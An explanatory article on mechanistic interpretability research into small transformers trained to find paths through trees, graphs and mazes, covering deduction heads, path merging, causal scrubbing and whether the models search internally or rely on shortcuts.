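# Path-finding and maze-solving transformers: internal search or accumulated shortcuts

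## What is a path-finding transformer asked to do, and what would count as search?

A path-finding transformer is a neural network of the kind behind modern language models, usually a very small one, trained to output a route through a graph or a maze. Given a written list of connections, a start and a goal, it outputs the sequence of places to pass through, or sometimes only the next one. Several of these networks score close to 100 percent on graphs that were not in their training data. Since about 2023, researchers have studied the inner workings of some of them to find out how. The networks could be following connections until they find the goal, or they could be using a collection of rules of thumb that happen to suit the training graphs.

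### Graphs and mazes as lists of tokens

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a directed graph, each edge points one way, from a parent to a child. A directed tree has one root, and every other node has exactly one parent, so only one path leads from the root to any given node. A node without children is a leaf. A directed acyclic graph, like a tree, has no loops, but its nodes may have several parents, so several paths may lead to the same node.

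The edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 5→6 form a tree. If the start is 1 and the goal is 6, the answer is 3, 5, 6, because the branch through 2 ends at 4. Adding an edge 4→6 would turn the tree into a directed acyclic graph with two routes to the goal, so 2 and 3 would both be correct first steps.

Mazes are graphs too, with cells as nodes and open passages between neighboring cells as edges. A wall is a missing edge. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presents software that much of the maze research uses to generate its data. One of its generators carves a maze by randomized depth-first search, which produces a tree, meaning that every cell is reachable and there are no loops. Another opens each possible passage independently with a fixed probability. Combining the two adds loops to the tree. Experimenters can control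 which kind of maze is generated, so they can train a model on one kind and test it on another.

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. For the five-edge example the input could be this line, with the edges in random order, then the goal, then the start:

`3 5 , 1 2 , 5 6 , 1 3 , 2 4 | 6 | 1`

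The correct continuation is `3 5 6`. After each output token, the program appends that token to the input and runs the network again. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this format for trees of 16 nodes. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) trains models to output only the next node and accepts any node on a path to the goal. Maze prompts are longer. A loop-free 6×6 maze has 35 passages, and at four tokens each (cell, connector, cell, separator), listing them takes 140 tokens. The model receives no picture, so it has to learn even that cell (2,3) is next to cell (2,4) from the data.

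In all these tasks, each prompt lists a new graph, which the model has to read before solving it. In other experiments, the model learns one fixed graph in its weights during training, and the test prompt contains no edges, only one or two nodes to specify the path. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) study a fixed graph of this kind in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They warn against applying conclusions from one setting to the other because, on the same type of graph, ordinary training fails at small sizes when the edges are in the prompt but succeeds at very large sizes when the edges are in the weights. They say the literature rarely makes this distinction explicit. A model with its graph in the weights can be tested on a start and goal that it has not seen paired before, but not on a new graph.

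### Choosing between 2 and 3

At node 1 of the example, one simple rule is to step to a child that has children of its own, regardless of the goal. This rule can't choose between nodes 2 and 3, because both have a child. It would correctly choose 3 if the edge 2→4 did not exist, since node 2 would then be a leaf. A search chooses 3 by following the edges from each child. Node 2 leads only to 4, while node 3 leads to 5 and then to the goal, 6. A search could also start at the goal and go back from 6 to 5 to 3, which is called backward chaining. In a tree, backward chaining never has to choose between branches, because no node has more than one parent.

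Kim and He give the difficulty of such a choice a number, the look-ahead:

$$L = \min\{|P|, \max_i |S_i|\}$$

Here P is the path from start to goal and the $S_i$ are the paths that leave the start in other directions. In the example, P has three edges and the only other branch has two, so L is 2. Two steps are enough to show that the branch through node 2 is a dead end, so the goal must lie the other way. The leaf rule works only when every wrong branch is one step long.

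Interest in telling search from shortcuts came out of AI safety. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong in May, proposed studying learned search in maze-solving transformers. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that runs an optimization process, possibly toward a different objective from the one used in training. Some accounts of how AI could go wrong presuppose a model that searches over actions in this way, and the post argued that the problem would probably be easier to solve if people understood how models search internally. Mazes suited this work because their structure is well studied, small models can handle them, and the experimenter can move the goal. For example, a co-author commented that if the target were always in the top right corner during training, a network might learn to head for that corner,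 and it would fail once the target was somewhere else.

The post defined search as explicitly considering possible future steps while deciding on the next one, and heuristics as shortcuts learned in training, such as memorized solutions to patterns that recur across mazes. The researchers saw a continuum between the two, and warned that sophisticated search might be difficult to distinguish from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes. They also thought it fairly plausible that their models would learn no systematic search. In a later project proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the same group was more confident, stating a belief that robustly solving mazes requires some kind of internal search. That claim depends heavily on what counts as "robustly". Researchers have since asked the same question about large language models, which *Do LLMs Build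 Spatial World Models?* (2026) tests on grid mazes.

### What one pass through the network can compute

Inside a transformer every token position has its own vector of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer reads from it and adds a result back. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from the vectors of some tokens to the vectors of others, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. For token i at layer ℓ,

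$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where a is the contribution of the attention heads and m that of the feed-forward part. After the last layer the network turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Most path-finding models use causal masking, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In the pair `3 5`, the position of the 3 has no access to the 5, so the position of the 5 is the first that can combine both ends of the edge. Only the last position in the prompt has access to the whole prompt. Kim and He remove the mask, reasoning that when edges are in random order, it helps if every token can use information from every other.

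A transformer runs a fixed number of layers in order. Layer 4 can use what layer 3 produced, but its own results can get back to layer 3 only through an output token, which enters the first layer as new input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest chain of elementary operations that a network can perform between one readable token and the next. The length of this chain is of order L(log T + log D), where L is now the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the vectors. For the largest Gemma 3 model, one of Google's open models, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, so doubling the input length adds only 20 operations to this bound. Each operation is something like a single addition or multiplication, and moving along one edge of a graph takes many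 of them. A bigger graph therefore lets the network do far more work in parallel but almost no more in sequence.

Textbook search follows one edge at a time, so it needs a chain of steps as long as the path. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports the theoretical consequence that a standard transformer writing no intermediate steps cannot solve directed graph connectivity for graphs of unlimited size, even with ideal weights. The proof relies on the standard assumption that certain classes of computational problems are distinct. Up to a given graph size, a deep enough network can solve the problem, and it does not need one layer per edge. If one position already holds the stretch from 1 to 5 and another holds the edge from 5 to 6, the next layer can join them in a single step. A model could therefore search correctly and still fail on every graph beyond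 a certain depth, which makes it harder to infer from such failures that a model is not searching.

### Map, traversal and shortcuts

People often conflate three claims about these models: that a model holds a map of the graph, that it traverses the graph, and that it applies shortcuts. All three can be true of the same model, and evidence for one may do little to support or rule out the others.

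A map, which many papers call a world model, is an internal representation of which nodes are connected. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that requires the representation to preserve the structure of the environment and to have a causal effect on what the model does. A model that uses a map should make legal moves on new graphs as well as old ones, without jumping straight from 1 to 6 or passing through walls. On graphs that are larger, deeper or differently shaped than those in training, its moves may well stay legal but lead the wrong way, because the map alone does not determine whether to choose 2 or 3. A model that relies entirely on shortcuts could still have an excellent map, since even the leaf rule depends on knowing which children have children.

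Traversal is the claim that matters for internal search. Under this claim, the network internally follows edges over several steps to find which next node leads to the goal. If so, the model should choose correctly on new samples whatever the wrong branches look like. If the goal changes from 6 to 4 and the edges stay the same, the answer should change from 3 to 2. On unfamiliar graphs, the model should succeed up to the depth its layers allow and have trouble beyond it. Errors should rise with look-ahead, and a differently shaped graph with short branches should cause few errors.

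A shortcut picks the next node from local or statistical cues without working out whether that node leads to the goal. It can do as well as search on new samples from the same generator, because the cue holds there too. On unfamiliar graphs, it should make errors wherever the cue fails, even if the graph is small. For example, the single edge 2→4 makes the leaf rule fail in a six-node graph.

High test accuracy alone does not show whether a model traverses the maze or uses shortcuts. For example, the sample maze in the post by tilmanr and colleagues is a 6×6 grid in which the route from (0,0) to (3,2) takes 23 moves. Nineteen of these follow corridors, where the only alternative is to turn back, and the other four are at forks. At two forks, the wrong turn leads into a cell with no other exit. At the other two, the wrong branch continues for up to four steps in one case and three in the other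 before it ends. A model that makes only legal moves, never turns back and never enters a cell without another exit would get 21 moves right and could guess at random for the remaining two. If each prediction starts from the correct route so far, the model would average 22 correct moves out of 23, or 96 percent. It would complete the whole maze one time in four.

Scoring complete routes is therefore stricter, but it helps only if the test set contains enough deep forks, and random graphs tend to contain too few. When Kim and He drew the edges of directed acyclic graphs at random, the look-ahead was usually 1 or 2, and larger values became exponentially rarer. A model they trained on such graphs had low accuracy at a look-ahead of 5, even though its training data included cases of that depth. This weakness would barely affect the model's score on a test set from the same generator.

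A model that scores almost perfectly on complete routes can also be using a mixture of methods. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a model that gives the correct full path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 unseen trees. They found that it uses both backward chaining and a version of the leaf rule. This rule raises the probability of children that are not leaves, and the model falls back on it when the goal is too far away.

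Failure on unfamiliar graphs also needs careful interpretation. It may come from the limit on depth, or simply from a cell name that never appeared in training. Spies and colleagues guarded against the naming problem by placing their 5×5 and 6×6 training mazes inside a 7×7 grid, so that every coordinate had appeared before they tested the larger size. Some behavior also falls between search and shortcuts. As the 2023 post pointed out, a model with fewer layers than the maze has steps must handle several steps at once. One way would be to treat everything between two forks as a single move. That still looks like search over larger pieces, but if the pieces are memorized corridor shapes, the search will be only as general as those shapes.

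### Tools for looking inside

Because behavior leaves so much open, researchers also examine the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. The simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a given fact from activations. To look for the edge 3→5, researchers run the network on thousands of graphs, record the vector at some position, and train the classifier to predict whether each graph contained that edge. If the probe succeeds on new graphs, the activations contain the information in a simple form. This is only a correlation, and later layers may not use the information. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, could read a maze's walls from a single vector, yet their models still produced some routes that went through walls.

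Activation patching tests use. It needs two prompts with different answers, say the example with goal 6 (answer 3) and the same edges with goal 4 (answer 2). Researchers store the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the run with goal 6, insert it into the run with goal 4, and measure the difference

$$LD = \text{Logit}(3) - \text{Logit}(2)$$

where a logit is the raw score that the network gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. If the difference rises, the component carries something that affects the choice. Patching does not show what that something is.

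Causal scrubbing goes after the content. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head writes down the node directly above the goal, here node 5, and nothing else of importance. Researchers then take a different tree that also has node 5 directly above its goal and put the head's output from that tree into the original run. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should do no harm. The score is the share of performance that survives,

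$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

with each L on the right a loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A value of 1 means that the swap cost nothing, and 0 that the model does no better than one that rates every token equally. Brinkmann and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence about a component's role than patching gives, because it ties the activation to a particular variable in a proposed algorithm.

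Sparse autoencoders require less of a prior guess about what the network represents than probes and scrubbing do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that encodes an activation vector as a few active features from a large set, then reconstructs the vector from them. The premise is that networks may store more features than their vectors have dimensions, in overlapping directions, and that a larger set with few features active at once can separate them. Researchers then check which features are active when the maze contains a given connection. This evidence is again correlational, so they also switch a feature on or off and see whether the route changes as if the maze had gained or lost a passage.

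A successful edit of this kind shows that the model uses its map. Whether it also shows traversal depends on which edge the researchers edit. Removing 2→4 would make node 2 a leaf, which would also affect the leaf rule. Replacing 5→6 with 4→6 is more informative because it moves the goal beyond node 2 while leaving nodes 2 and 3 with one child each. This edit doesn't affect the leaf rule, but a model that searches has to change its answer.

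## How does a transformer find a path through a tree it has never seen?

Brinkmann and colleagues worked out in detail how one small transformer solves a larger version of the tree task from the five-edge example. Their trees have 16 nodes and are binary, meaning that no node has more than two children. The model has to output the path from the root to a goal leaf. The researchers shuffled the list of 15 edges for every tree in the training data so that the order would not reveal the path.

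The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7 percent of new ones completely. It can't have memorized them, since there are more than 10¹⁷ labeled trees of this kind. Although the model writes the path one node at a time, at a root with two children it has to choose between them in its first output token, and the right choice may depend on an edge ten steps further down.

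### Climbing from the goal

One of the trees in the paper's appendix reaches the model as the following line, where 11 is the goal and 9 the root:

`10 11 , 12 10 , 6 12 , 3 2 , 0 6 , 4 3 , 15 0 , 14 4 , 13 15 , 8 14 , 5 13 , 7 8 , 1 5 , 9 7 , 9 1 | 11 : 9`

The correct path is 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11, which has nine edges. The only other branch goes from 9 through 7, 8, 14, 4 and 3 to 2. The tree forks only at the root, where the model must choose between 1 and 7. After that, it only has to follow a path that doesn't branch.

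The attention head in layer 1 prepares the prompt for the climb by copying the parent in each edge into the position of the child, so the position of the 11 in `10 11` now holds both 10 and 11. The causal mask allows copying only in this direction. The head also copies the goal, 11, into the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Linear probes confirm both steps. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on 8,000 examples and scored them with F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and equals 1.00 when there are none. Probes reading the whole edge from the child's position scored 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. From the parent's position, they still scored only 0.19 after layer 1, as expected given the mask. For probes reading the goal from the positions where the model outputs the path, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

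From layer 2 on, each layer can climb one edge. The heads that do this are called deduction heads. If the prompt contains an edge from A to B, and the current position holds B, a deduction head brings in A:

$$[A][B] \dots [B] \rightarrow [A]$$

The last position holds 11, so the head in layer 2 attends to the place in the edge list where 11 appears as a child. Layer 1 has already put the parent, 10, at that place, and the head copies 10 into the last position. Layer 3 then uses 10 to fetch 12, and layer 4 uses 12 to fetch 6. With L layers the model can climb L−1 edges this way, or five here.

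Deduction heads work in the opposite direction from induction heads, which researchers already knew from language models. An induction head completes a repeated pair forward, so once B has followed A, it predicts B when A appears again. On a tree, that would be a step down from parent to child, and a node with two children would offer two ways to complete the pair. A deduction head steps up from child to parent, which leaves only one option because each child has one parent.

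Five edges of climbing are enough for the later part of the example. Suppose the model has output the path as far as 0, which leaves four edges to the goal. The climb from 11 passes through 10 and 12 and reaches 6 in layer 4. Since 6 is the child of 0 on the way to the goal, it is the correct next token. The climb has to stop there, because continuing to 0 and 15 would overshoot the answer. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head in such cases.

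It is less clear what stops the climb. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) studied similar models at a weekend research event, a year before two of them co-authored the later paper. They suggested that the feed-forward part of each layer checks whether the climb has reached its end, but they inferred this from attention patterns and did not test it.

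The best evidence for the climb is causal scrubbing. The hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal into the last position. In the example, the head in layer 4 should write 6, so replacing its output with its output on any other tree where 6 is three edges above the goal should work equally well. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and recovered close to 100 percent of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges.

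On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still passed this test, but swapping the output of the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. So the hypothesis holds for the first four layers on all trees, but not for the last two when the goal is too far away for a simple climb.

The researchers could also read some of the mechanism directly from the weights. The layer 1 head's weights link each child's position to the position just before it, and the layer 2 head's weights match nodes as the climb requires. Later layers were intractable to read this way because the feed-forward parts alter what passes from one head to the next. The case for deduction heads in those layers depends on the scrubbing results and on a less direct check. For that check, the researchers replaced the last few layers with a linear map trained to predict the next token,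 then displayed the best guess available at each layer on the tree. The displays illustrate the climb on particular trees but don't prove that later layers use it.

### Paths longer than five edges

In the example, the goal is nine edges from the root. A climb through all six layers reaches only node 15, three edges short of node 1. The model still solves most problems of this length, partly because it climbs from several places at once.

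The model also builds parts of the path at register tokens, positions whose own content it doesn't need. Some are punctuation marks, and others are the parent tokens in the edge list, which become redundant once layer 1 has copied them to the children. Layer 1 copies some node of the tree into each register token, and the deduction heads then climb from that node just as they climb from the goal. After a few layers, each register token holds a short stretch of path. In the last layers, the model copies the stretches that overlap with the climb from the goal into the last position, a step called path merging.

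The table shows how merging could solve the example if two register tokens near the end of the edge list started from nodes 6 and 13. The starting nodes and the order of the merges are illustrative, because the paper does not trace the merging circuit in this detail.

| After layer | Last position | Register token starting at 6 | Register token starting at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
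| 2 | 11, 10 | 6, 0 | 13, 5 |
| 3 | 11, 10, 12 | 6, 0, 15 | 13, 5, 1 |
| 4 | 11, 10, 12, 6 | 6, 0, 15, 13 | 13, 5, 1, 9 |
| 5 | 11, 10, 12, 6, 0, 15, 13 | | |
| 6 | 11, 10, 12, 6, 0, 15, 13, 5, 1, 9 | | |

In layer 5, the last position holds 6, finds a stretch that begins with 6, and copies the rest of it. Layer 6 does the same with 13. The chain now extends from the goal to the root, and the node just below the root is 1.

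The register tokens have no information about the goal, because it comes after the edge list in the prompt and the causal mask prevents earlier positions from using it. Brinkmann and colleagues found, across 1,000 trees, that the node a register token starts from depends mostly on the token's position. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. The weights of the layer 1 head partly explain this pattern, because they match particular positions with particular nodes. The starting nodes are therefore close to arbitrary with respect to the problem, and many of the stretches of path computed from them will be useless for a given goal. Computing them adds no extra layers, though, since all positions run in parallel.

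Merging can extend a path much faster than climbing. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) considers a transformer that can match only neighboring positions and identical tokens, and does so at many positions in parallel. The number of reasoning steps it can cover in L layers grows at a rate between $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$, depending on how the input is arranged. For six layers, these are 32 and 243. The longest possible path in a tree of 16 nodes has 15 edges, so six layers are enough in principle for every tree in the dataset, though this model may not merge well enough to use that capacity.

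Two experiments support the account of register tokens. In one, the researchers used a linear probe to read the stored stretch from each register token after layer 4, and it reached an F1 of 92.82 out of 100. They had worked out what each token should contain by looking at the attention patterns, which concentrate almost entirely on one position at a time. The probe therefore shows that the stretches seen in the attention patterns are present in the activations, but not that the model uses them.

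The other experiment tests whether the model uses the stored stretches. Brinkmann and colleagues took trees with long paths and, at nodes with more than one child, replaced the contents of the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree. They did this in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. When the goal was up to four edges away, the replacement made no difference to the scores of the candidate next nodes. At five edges it made a very small difference, and beyond that a large one. This fits the account, in which the model should need the stored stretches only when the simple climb doesn't reach far enough. But the predictions did not depend on the stretches alone, and the researchers looked for what else contributed.

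### The fallback

They found a version of the leaf rule, which they call one-step lookahead. Probes on the last position could not recover the current node's children at all after layer 4, but their F1 score was 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. For which of these children are leaves, the F1 score rose from 49.71 after layer 5 to 95.76 after layer 6. The climbing hypothesis also failed on long paths in these two layers.

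The rule works by adding up contributions to each node's score. At the current node, the heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge in the list except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. Every node already on the path also lowers its own score.

At node 9 in the example, the heads skip the edges 9→7 and 9→1. The edge 1→5 raises 1 and lowers 5, then 5→13 raises 5 and lowers 13, and so on down the corridor. Nodes in the middle of a corridor are raised once and lowered once, and the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves such as 2 are only lowered. Nodes 1 and 7 are only raised, because the heads skip the edges that would have lowered them. These two nodes therefore stand out from all the others, and the model will make a legal move. It can't tell from this which of the two to choose, so on this tree the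 fallback is a guess between them, and a reliable answer has to come from the merged stretches.

If 7 had been a leaf, no edge would have raised it, and the rule would have picked 1 correctly. Cases like this are common on long paths because the trees are so small. A path of m edges uses m+1 of the 16 nodes and leaves 15−m for everything else. The leaf rule fails at a fork only if the wrong branch has at least two nodes, so the number of such forks along the path is at most

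$$\frac{15-m}{2}$$

A path of nine edges can have at most three deep forks, a path of twelve edges only one, and a path of fourteen edges none. Shorter paths can have more, but the model solves those by climbing from the goal. So the fallback works well on the long paths, where the model needs it. In larger trees, a long path could pass many deep forks, and the fallback would lose most of its usefulness.

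It is hard to say how much of the model's success on long paths comes from merging and how much from the fallback. Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing while leaving intact what the last two layers take from the register tokens and from the children's positions in the edge list, and recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths. Because this preserved both mechanisms at once, the experiment shows only that together they account for most of what the climb leaves unexplained. In *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a set of course notes that covers the paper, Prakash comments that the individual parts have causal support, but that a causal test of the complete mechanism would be more convincing.

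### Is this a search?

One could object to calling this a search because climbing through a tree never involves a choice. In the example, 11 leads only to 10 and 10 only to 12, so the model can't take a wrong turn. A textbook search keeps track of alternatives and abandons the ones that fail, whereas a deduction head only looks up one entry in a list, and five in a row perform five look-ups.

A later replication found that the path is much easier to write backward, from leaf to root. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained a two-layer model with no feed-forward parts on 16-node trees. The model reached 54 percent accuracy after 50 passes through the training data when it had to write the path from root to leaf, but 99.7 percent after two passes when it had to write the path from leaf to root. Writing the path upward takes one look-up per output token, since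 each token determines the next look-up, whereas writing it downward requires the model to complete the whole climb before it can write anything. The original task is therefore hard because the model must do many look-ups in a single forward pass and give the result in reverse order. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that even one layer is enough if the model may write out the climb before the answer.

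Sheshadri and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection with a broader definition. They count a mechanism as search or planning if it repeats some step until it has worked out which action serves a given goal, ideally for many different goals. The tree circuit fits this definition because it takes several dependent steps and the goal determines where it begins. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the goal's role by patching between two prompts with the same tree but different goals. Replacing the goal's activation before the first layer had a large effect on which branch their model chose, whereas a leaf rule would not have responded to the goal at all. Replacing it after the first layer had little effect, because the model had already copied the goal to where it was needed.

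Internal search, as defined here, requires only that the network follow edges over several steps to find the move that leads to the goal. The circuit does this on paths of up to five edges, and the evidence for that is very strong. On longer paths, the model combines search with a shortcut, in unknown proportions. The objection is still right that the experiment can't show whether a transformer can handle alternatives, because a tree read from the bottom up doesn't contain any. The register tokens come closest, since the model uses them to trace parts of the tree that may turn out to be irrelevant, but joining two of these parts just means finding a shared node, which is one more look-up.

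Graphs in which a node can have several parents are a harder test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second model on 16-node graphs where every node can be reached from every other, usually by more than one route. Its first three layers contained heads that looked much like those in the tree model, with one copying the goal and two others tracing the path backward from it. For this model, their only evidence was attention patterns. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues later found that models trained on general graphs merge whole sets of reachable nodes, whereas the tree model merges single stretches of path.

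### Replications and limits

Maltoni and Ferrara started from the code and data that Brinkmann and colleagues had released, and found some problems. The code measured accuracy per token, which is more lenient than requiring the complete path to be right. The original paper describes the trees as drawn uniformly from all trees with 16 nodes, but the program first built the path to the goal at a set length and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order. As a result, any parent not on the path to the goal had a lower number than its children. An edge such as 12→3 therefore revealed that 12 was on the correct path.

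The model could have used this as a shortcut for choosing at forks. Maltoni and Ferrara removed the pattern, gave each node the same token whether it appeared as parent or child, and counted only complete paths as correct. A six-layer model trained on 150,000 of the new trees reached 99.9 percent accuracy, so the model doesn't need the numbering to solve the task. The example tree above doesn't follow the pattern either, since its side branch goes from 14 to 4, 3 and 2.

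The numbering mattered a great deal on a different task. Maltoni and Ferrara removed one edge from each tree and trained the model to output a single token indicating whether the goal was still reachable from the root. Accuracy was 80 to 90 percent with the original numbering and 50 to 60 percent without it, while guessing would give 50 percent. The same kind of network, on nearly the same trees, learned to follow edges when it had to output the path, but a statistical trick when it only had to output yes or no.

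Maltoni and Ferrara explain this by saying that the path gives the model prediction tasks of increasing difficulty. During training the model sees the correct earlier nodes of the path, so predicting the last node takes hardly any climbing, the one before it takes a little more, and so on back to the root. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at predicting nodes near the goal than nodes far from it. An example with a yes-or-no answer contains no such easy cases. Maltoni and Ferrara also found that after two passes, paths of intermediate length were the hardest. They attribute this to the greater number of forks in those trees, which agrees with the bound on deep forks above. They rely largely on the original analysis for the internal mechanism, and they list the merging of paths among the things still poorly understood.

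Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analyzed its mechanisms only on lists in backward order, which run from the leaves to the root, as in the example. The order matters because the causal mask keeps each position from using later ones. In backward order, the edge 12→10 always comes after 10→11, so information that 12 is the grandparent of 11 can't reach the position of 11. In a shuffled list, 12→10 sometimes comes first, and then it can.

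In the earlier tree model studied by Sheshadri and colleagues, the end of the edge 14→10 attended to the edge 7→14 in the second layer and to 8→7 in the third, so positions in the edge list were following the tree upward on their own. This stopped when the researchers put the edges in backward order, but the model still found the path. The published circuit may therefore leave out a mechanism that is active on most ordinary prompts. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) describes the same complication for other graphs, where a model with a causal mask has to learn one rule for edges that come before their continuation and another for edges that come after it. Brinkmann and colleagues report that preliminary observations on other orders suggest similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

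Later papers have found parts of this circuit in other transformers. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that transformers merge the tokens of edges when they look for paths, much as layer 1 does here, and do so in higher layers when graphs are denser. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a circuit that reasons backward from the end node on star graphs, which are trees with several unbranched arms. This circuit appeared in a small model trained to predict two tokens ahead, but not in one trained to predict only the next token. A larger model with eight layers showed the same attention pattern.

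Brinkmann and colleagues do not report how their model performs on trees of any other size, but several details suggest that it would do badly. The model has no token for a 17th node, and its 63 positions are just enough for 15 edges and the longest possible path. Smaller trees would avoid both problems, but the head in layer 1 finds the goal by its position in the prompt, which is always 45. With 12 nodes, the goal would be at position 33. The register tokens also choose their starting nodes largely by position. The climbing procedure would work on a tree of any size, but this network has learned a version closely tied to prompts of one length.

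## Can a transformer learn to search graphs with more than one way to a node?

Climbing from the goal works in a tree because every node has only one parent. When a node can have several parents, some may not lead back to the start, so a model that follows only one can miss the path. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, by Abulhair Saparov and eight colleagues, reports that transformers can learn to search such graphs if the graphs are small and the training data contains enough hard cases. Training succeeds less often as the graphs grow.

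One example in the paper has the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, with 8 as the start and 6 as the goal. The model has to output only the next node, 3. The look-ahead is 2, because the path 8→3→6 and the wrong branch 8→4→1 both have two edges. Searching backward from 6 leads to 3, whose parents are 8 and 2. The search has to keep both parents, because no path leads from 8 to 2 and a search that continued only through 2 would never find the start.

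Each edge takes three tokens (a marker and two node numbers), and the start and goal take five more, so a 128-token prompt has room for 41 edges. The largest graphs have 41 nodes. The models have six layers with one attention head each. The researchers generated new graphs throughout training, 883 million in all, and removed any that were also in the test set.

### Three ways to generate training graphs

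Kim and He compared models trained on three kinds of graphs. The first kind comes from a generator they call naive, which puts the nodes in order and gives each one parents chosen at random from the nodes before it. A node gets one parent with probability 5/8, and two, three or four parents with probability 1/8 each. The generator then shuffles the node numbers and picks a start and a goal at random, rejecting pairs with no path between them.

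These graphs are rarely deep because a parent can come from anywhere earlier in the line, so each step backward skips about half of the remaining nodes on average. A path back from the 40th node might pass through the 20th, 10th and 5th, getting near the beginning in a few steps. The look-ahead is often even smaller, because it can't exceed the length of the longest wrong branch. In a sample of 10 million naive graphs with 41 nodes, look-aheads above 6 were so rare that the paper calls them astronomically unlikely.

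The star generator puts the start at the center of a star graph and the goal at the end of one arm, and varies the number and length of the arms. Models that learn to predict a whole path token by token are known to fail on star graphs, but here the model outputs only the first node and has no causal mask.

The researchers designed the balanced generator to make shortcuts useless. It first picks a look-ahead from 1 to 20, with each value equally likely, and builds a chain of that many edges from the start to the goal. It then adds one or more wrong branches that are as long as the correct path or one edge longer, so that none of them reaches a dead end early.

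At this point the graph is still a star, in which the start has no parent and every other node has exactly one. A model could exploit that regularity, so the generator adds a chain leading into the start and a few extra nodes with up to three parents and three children, which it tends to connect to nodes that already have many edges. The look-ahead can't exceed 20 because two branches of 20 edges use up all 41 nodes.

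The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on graphs held out from training. The last row is for a model trained on balanced graphs with look-aheads of 12 or less.

| Trained on | Naive graphs | Stars | Balanced, look-ahead 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 49 |
| Stars | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 97 |
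| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 49 |

The model trained on naive graphs scores 99 percent on that kind of graph, but on balanced graphs its accuracy drops sharply between a look-ahead of 4 and 5. From 5 on, its scores are close to what guessing among the branches would give. They rise again at greater look-aheads only because guessing gets easier. A graph has room for up to seven wrong branches at a look-ahead of 5 but just one at 14 or more, where a random choice is right about half the time.

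The model trained on stars scores at least 92 percent on balanced graphs of every depth but reaches only 65 percent on naive graphs. A likely reason is that no node in a star has more than one parent, whereas about three in eight nodes in a naive graph do. The model may have learned to follow separate chains but not what to do when they join.

Only the model trained on balanced graphs of all depths did well on every test. Its results on naive graphs and stars are evidence against a shortcut tied to the training generator, because it hadn't been trained on graphs of either shape. Kim and He conclude that a model that masters the balanced training data can search almost any graph, but their tests don't support so broad a claim, because hardly any test graph was both deep and densely connected. Balanced graphs contain at most about six nodes beyond the start and its branches, and at a look-ahead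 of 20 they contain none, so the deepest test graphs are stars with two arms. Naive graphs have many nodes with several parents but are very shallow.

The model trained on look-aheads up to 12 could go slightly deeper than its training data. It scored 99 percent at 13 and 96 percent at 14, then fell to 84 percent at 15 and 67 percent at 16, and was close to guessing from 17 on. The researchers' explanation depends on the algorithm they found inside the models.

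### Merging sets of reachable nodes

According to Kim and He, the position of each node in the prompt stores a set of nodes that are reachable from it. At first the set contains only the node itself. In each layer, attention finds a node u at the edge of node v's set and adds u's set to v's:

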